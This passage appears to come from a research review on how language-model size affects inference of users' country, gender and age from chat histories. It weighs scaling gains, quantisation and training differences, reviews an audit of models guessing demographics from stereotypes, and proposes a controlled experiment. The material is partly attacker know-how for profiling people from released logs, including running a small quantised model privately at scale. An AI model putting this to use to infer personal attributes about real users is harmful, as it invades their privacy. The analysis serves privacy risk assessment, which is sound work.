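The models may have kept improving without scoring higher, because a reply of a few sentences may not contain enough evidence for a better guess. In 2023, GPT-4 was right on 94.7% of the easiest examples and 64.7% of the hardest. A test of today's strongest models would need longer texts and more hard cases with reliable labels.

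DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only one of these newer models whose size is public. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 670 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. That makes it nearly ten times as large as Llama-3.3 70B by total parameters, but about half as large by parameters used per token. Two of the Mistral models in SynthPAI have the same design. Any chart of accuracy against size has to be labeled with the count used, because the choice can change the slope.

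Makhlouf and colleagues also read their May results as evidence that models with this kind of sparse design are better at attribute inference, because Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the average of the two Llama 2 models by 22.9 points. But the Llama models are more than two years older and have far fewer total parameters, and the 7B model's score was probably too low. The researchers ran Llama on their own machines but used the other models through public websites, where the company controls the settings. The comparison can't separate the effect of the design from the effects of any of these differences.

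### The gain per doubling in the running example

Because model sizes span such a wide range, it makes more sense to count doublings than to count parameters. For two models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *N*₁ and *N*₂, the average gain per doubling is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) / log₂(*N*₂/*N*₁)

From 8B to 70B there are log₂(70/8) = 3.13 doublings. Applied to the four-model table, the formula gives these gains in points per doubling:

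| Step | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 12B | 6.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 12B to 32B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 32B to 70B | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 8B to 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by between four and five points per doubling of model size for all three attributes. Fitting a straight line to all four models gives slightly lower gains of 4.6 points for country, 4.3 for gender and 4.0 for age. With 100 cases per model, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 1 to 8 points for country and from almost 0 to 8 for age.

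These figures are close to the 4.5 points per doubling for Llama 2 on PersonalReddit, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one test used eight attributes and labels from annotators, while the other used one attribute at a time and labels from a survey. The interval in the running example is also wide enough to include almost any plausible result. Other pairs of models gave very different figures. Going from Llama-2 7B to 13B works out at 18 points per doubling in Makhlouf and colleagues' test, but about 3 points on the same examples in Yan and colleagues' test.

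In the four-model table, every step up in size is also a change of developer, and no step raises accuracy by more than six points. Yan and colleagues found differences of up to 13 points between models of nearly the same size, so a change of developer alone could produce any of these steps or hide an effect of size. The pattern is therefore not a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts how well a model of a given size will do and that researchers usually fit to many models they trained in the same way.

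The gain per doubling also can't stay constant for long, because at 4.8 points, accuracy on country would pass 100% at a little over 800 billion parameters. The curve must flatten before that, but four data points between 8B and 70B can't show where. They also give no reason to expect the same gain below 8B, where the Llama 3.2 models improved by about 13 points per doubling on the 525 examples.

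## What else changes with model size

Larger models could guess better for several reasons. If they mainly know more obscure facts, they should improve most on country, but if they mainly combine weak clues better, they should improve at least as much on gender and age. In the four-model table, the gains from 8B to 70B were nearly equal, at 15 points for country, 14 for gender and 13 for age.

### Rare facts

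A student who asks ChatGPT for help with the MDCAT is probably in Pakistan, where medical schools use that exam to select students. India's equivalent, the NEET, has far more candidates and appears far more often online. A small model that has learned only about the NEET must rely on weaker clues, such as prices in rupees, and may answer "India".

Knowledge of obscure facts clearly grows with model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many were about details such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, or 4.8 points per doubling. The gain per tenfold increase was 7 points on the easiest level, 30 on the middle one and 2 on the hardest, so the overall figure depends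 on the mix of questions. The gain for country in the four-model table is also 4.8 points per doubling, but the match is a coincidence.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, separated the effect of size from the effect of how common a topic is. They asked 16 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. The quality of the answers, from 0 to 1, roughly followed this formula:

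quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the parameter count in billions, *S* is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a topic with a million works, the formula gives 0.25 for an 8B model and 0.57 for a 70B model. With only 100 works, it gives 0.05 and 0.18, so the large model's result on the rare topic is lower than the small model's on the common one. The formula explains 60% of the variation. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) had already related accuracy on rare facts to the logarithm of model size.

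PersonalReddit offers a test closer to attribute inference, because Staab and colleagues recorded whether the human labeller had needed a web search (hardness 4) or only some reasoning (hardness 3). In their anonymisation test, which covered five attributes but not gender, GPT-4 guessed 84.2% of the search labels and 77.9% of the reasoning labels correctly. These percentages fit 32 of 38 labels and 74 of 95, so the difference could easily be chance. Most of the search labels were also locations, which GPT-4 generally guessed better than ages. Masking names and places lowered its accuracy by 31.6 points on the search labels and 13.6 on the reasoning labels, which suggests that the search answers often depended on recognising a single name. These results cover only GPT-4, so they don't show what a smaller model would have missed.

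The labels are better evidence about which attributes need rare facts. The labellers needed a simple lookup for 15% of locations, but only 4% of genders and 4% of ages. In one of the exceptions that Staab and colleagues illustrate, a writer in Switzerland had to do "RS" before university, which is basic military training and compulsory only for men. Such clues to gender and age are too uncommon for better factual knowledge to raise accuracy much.

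### Languages, weak clues and readable answers

Better Portuguese should add little to a model's accuracy on country, because the model only has to recognise the language, which even an 8B model can do. Understanding the text matters more for gender, because a Brazilian woman thanks ChatGPT with "obrigada" and a man with "obrigado". Hindi verbs also often show the speaker's gender. The Rutgers filter probably let such words through, since they aren't statements about the user. But command of language generally seems to grow slowly with size. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), scores for linguistic competence rose half as steeply with the logarithm of size as scores for stored facts.

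Combining weak clues could matter much more. Suppose a history contains ten unrelated clues, each 1.5 times as common among women as among men. The Rutgers cohort has about one woman for every two men, so a model that notices only one clue should still answer "male", because the probability of a woman is 44%. A model that notices all ten should multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, raising the probability to 97%. Real clues overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Guessing age probably depends most on this skill, since the 70B model improved by nine points on age when it read the whole history instead of the first 5%. None of the studies covered here tests whether larger models combine clues better. A study could test this by giving models of every size both short and long histories. If larger models do combine clues better, the gap between sizes should widen as the text gets longer.

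Larger models also make fewer formatting mistakes. If one in ten of the 8B model's answers was unreadable, repairing them would raise its accuracy by about eight points on country, seven on gender and four on age. That would close half the gap with the 70B model on country and gender.

| What larger models may do better | Country | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rare facts | Clear gain | Little gain | Little gain |
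| Understand other languages | Little gain | Some gain where grammar marks gender | Little gain |
| Combine weak clues | Some gain | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Give readable answers | Largest gain in points | Nearly as large | Smaller gain |

The four-model table can't rule out any of these explanations. Its nearly equal gains don't look like the effect of factual knowledge alone, but with 100 cases per model, the true gain for country could be anywhere from 16 points smaller to 20 points larger than the gain for age.

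### What else differs between the four models

The models also differ in when their developers released them, how much text they learned from and which languages they cover:

| Model | Release | Training text, in tokens | Languages the developer lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | July 2024 | 15 trillion | 8 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | July 2024 | Undisclosed | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 119 |
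| Llama-3.3 70B | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 8 |

All four lists include Portuguese and Hindi, but only Qwen3's includes Urdu, Pakistan's national language.

Differences between developers could explain all of the 70B model's lead on country. Li found that Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had as much factual knowledge as typical models about four times their size, while several small Qwen models had only as much as typical models less than half their size. On Li's trend line, a fourfold difference in size corresponds to nine or ten points, and Llama 3.3 70B led Qwen3 32B by only six. Smith and colleagues also found differences of up to 0.23 in quality between models with the same parameter count, for example between the 8B models from Meta and Alibaba.

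Release date matters less for facts than for reasoning. Li found that factual accuracy among models of the same size rose by only 0.13 points per month, which is compatible with no improvement. For reasoning tests, Li cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed to reach a given level of capability halves every 3.5 months. If the same were true of combining weak clues, Qwen3 32B's later release date, nearly five months after Llama-3.3 70B's, would cancel out Llama's advantage in size, and the four-model table would understate the effect of size.

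More training text can help too. In tests on 525 synthetic examples, Makhlouf and colleagues found that models trained on more text generally guessed personal attributes better. They warn that these models also differed in design and training, so the amount of text may not be the cause. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) gives clearer evidence, but only about rare words, which models of a fixed size handled better after training on 100 million words than on 10 million.

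### Whether 4-bit storage hurts small models more

Zaman and Garimella ran all four models in 4-bit form, which is fair only if quantisation costs each of them about the same. Very small models clearly lose more. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 4 bits cost Qwen2.5 0.5B two fifths of its correct answers, while the 32B model lost almost nothing. For models in the range of the running example, the losses are smaller and less regular. The table adds results from *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) and *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026):

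| Model | Test | Accuracy at higher precision | Accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Basic maths | 21.3% (8-bit) | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Data engineering | 81.3% (16-bit) | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Finnish health records | 95.1% (16-bit) | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Basic maths | 73.1% (8-bit) | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Finnish health records | 95.3% (16-bit) | 92.1% |

The largest model in the table lost more from quantization than the 9B model did, although the tests differ. In the data-engineering study, a 4B model scored eight points higher at 4 bits than in its original form, probably by chance. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports a usual loss of 1% to 4%, with exceptions such as a 14% drop for Llama-2 7B on one task. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit models of all sizes stayed close to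 their originals.

The method of quantisation can matter more than the number of bits. On the Finnish records, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B fell to 65.1% at 8 bits, far below its 4-bit accuracy, and *OWL* (2025) also reports lower accuracy at 8 bits than at 4 on passages from novels. Quantisation can also reduce accuracy on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025), small models usually lost more accuracy, but one 4-bit method cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B by 59% on a multilingual test, while Qwen2.5 72B lost nothing. Llama-3.3 70B has the same architecture as Llama-3.1 70B and was given long histories in several languages, so quantisation may be one reason its accuracy on Brazilians fell as it was given more text.

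The damage from quantization depends on language mainly for small models and non-Latin scripts. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports losses of at most 5.4% in English, but Qwen 3.5 4B fell to 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where random guessing gives 10%. Many Indians speak Hindi and many Nigerians speak Yoruba, though most donors in the Rutgers study probably wrote in English. Portuguese is probably less affected, because *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) found that even 3-bit storage did only slightly more damage in French and Spanish than in English. For Llama 3.3 70B, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra loss outside English with one common family of quantization methods.

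Quantisation probably accounts for no more than a few points of the gap between 8B and 70B, and it could have narrowed the gap rather than widened it. Running the 8B model at 16 bits on the same users would show how much quantisation changed that model's accuracy, and its weights would need only about 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Why larger models still guess from stereotypes

Using a stereotype that is true on average raises accuracy, so there is no reason to expect a better model to stop using it. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who ask about Linux are men, and nothing else in their messages indicates gender. A model that randomly answers "male" 80% of the time and "female" 20% of the time classifies about 68 people correctly, while one that always answers "male" classifies 80 correctly but gets all 20 women wrong. A larger model would do better on the women only if their messages did contain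 other clues that a smaller model would miss.

*DAIQ* tested whether models guess demographics when they have almost no information about the asker. It started with 234 everyday questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and kept the 212 without names, pronouns or other explicit demographic markers. It then asked 18 models to guess the asker's gender, race, income, education and whether they lived in a city, with two options for each attribute, such as male or female and black or white. The main measure was the response rate, the share of questions for which a model chose an option instead of declining to guess.

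GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. Group sizes in a follow-up analysis show how often some models guessed gender:

| Model | Answered "male" | Answered "female" | Share of the 212 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 157 | 53 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 105 | 64 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 66% |

Most models guessed "male" more often than "female", and nearly all overwhelmingly chose "white", "urban" and "highly educated". Varying the randomness setting barely changed these tendencies.

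Across the audit's seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, how often a model guessed rather than declined did not rise or fall steadily with size. Among the open models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.3 70B guessed most readily, although the second is more than 20 times as large. Phi-4-mini, a small model, often declined to guess gender or race. So did Qwen2.5 72B, but it guessed education for more than 95% of questions. Some larger models, including Qwen2.5 32B, wrote that the evidence was weak but still gave the stereotyped answer.

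The response rates overstate how often models make such guesses unprompted, because the researchers told the models to pick the best option and didn't offer "unknown". When they added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. The audit also can't measure accuracy, because the questions had no real authors. It is still relevant to the Rutgers study, whose gender prompt also allowed only "Male" or "Female", so any default a model had would become an answer about a real person.

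### A test that would isolate size

The cleanest practical test would use one model family at four or more sizes and keep everything else the same. Qwen2.5 would suit this because its 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B models belong to one release and cover more than four doublings in size.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| One family and one release | Differences in developer, date, training text and languages |
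| The same precision, preferably 16-bit | Quantisation that costs some sizes more than others |
| The same 700 or so people for every model | One model drawing easier cases |
| The same filtered text, cut to a fixed number of tokens | Larger models receiving more evidence or handling long inputs better |
| The same limit on reasoning | Larger models gaining from longer deliberation |
| A separate count of unreadable answers | Formatting mistakes that look like poor inference |

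The reasoning limit matters because the effect of extended reasoning varies widely between models. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found changes in factual accuracy from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, with an average gain of 2.3. If only the larger models reasoned at length, this alone could create a gap as wide as the one in the four-model table.

A curve fitted to the results should flatten as accuracy approaches 100%. A simple choice is

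log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log₂ *N*

where *p* is accuracy, *N* is the parameter count, and *a* and *b* come from the data. The gain per doubling is then about *b* × *p*(1 − *p*). The smallest and largest models in the running example give a *b* of 0.27 for country, so a doubling would add about six points at 68% accuracy, four at 83% and just over one at 95%. Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for *b*, as long as each new sample keeps all the models' answers about a person together.

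That interval doesn't cover quirks of individual models, so the researcher should also refit the curve with each size left out in turn. Smith and colleagues, for example, found a slope for Qwen3 more than 50% steeper than for three other families, largely because the smallest Qwen3 model could recall almost no references. Repeating the test on a second family would show whether the result is general. Even within one family, the developer may not have trained every size the same way. Meta, for instance, made its 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by shrinking a larger one and training them partly on larger models' outputs.

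Researchers could also test why size helps by giving every model a short glossary of exams, currencies and place names from many countries. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* reports that models no longer struggled with rare facts when given a passage containing the answer. If the glossary helped the smaller models catch up on country but not on gender or age, missing facts would be the likely reason for their lower accuracy on country.

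### Why a data holder may care more about the best model

A company deciding whether to release chat logs needs to know what the strongest likely adversary could learn from them, which the average gain per doubling of model size doesn't show. Similarly, under Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including available technology and its development. Correctly guessing that someone is a woman under 25 doesn't identify her by itself, but combining such guesses can single someone out.

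The 70B model in the Rutgers study is no longer close to the best available. On Li's trend line, a typical 70B model would answer about 54% of the factual questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 83% and Claude Fable 5 answered 80%. The developers of both have since released stronger models. Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that closed models might infer more than theirs, or less if the closed models refuse to answer. A data holder should therefore test the strongest closed model that will answer as well as the strongest open one, and keep in mind that nobody can take back published logs when a better model appears.

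Size still affects who can carry out the attack and how much it costs. A 9B model quantized to 4 bits fits in about 6.5 gigabytes of memory, so someone with an ordinary gaming computer could profile thousands of users without any company seeing the requests. If such a model can already guess an attribute well, restricting access to the largest models won't keep that attribute private.
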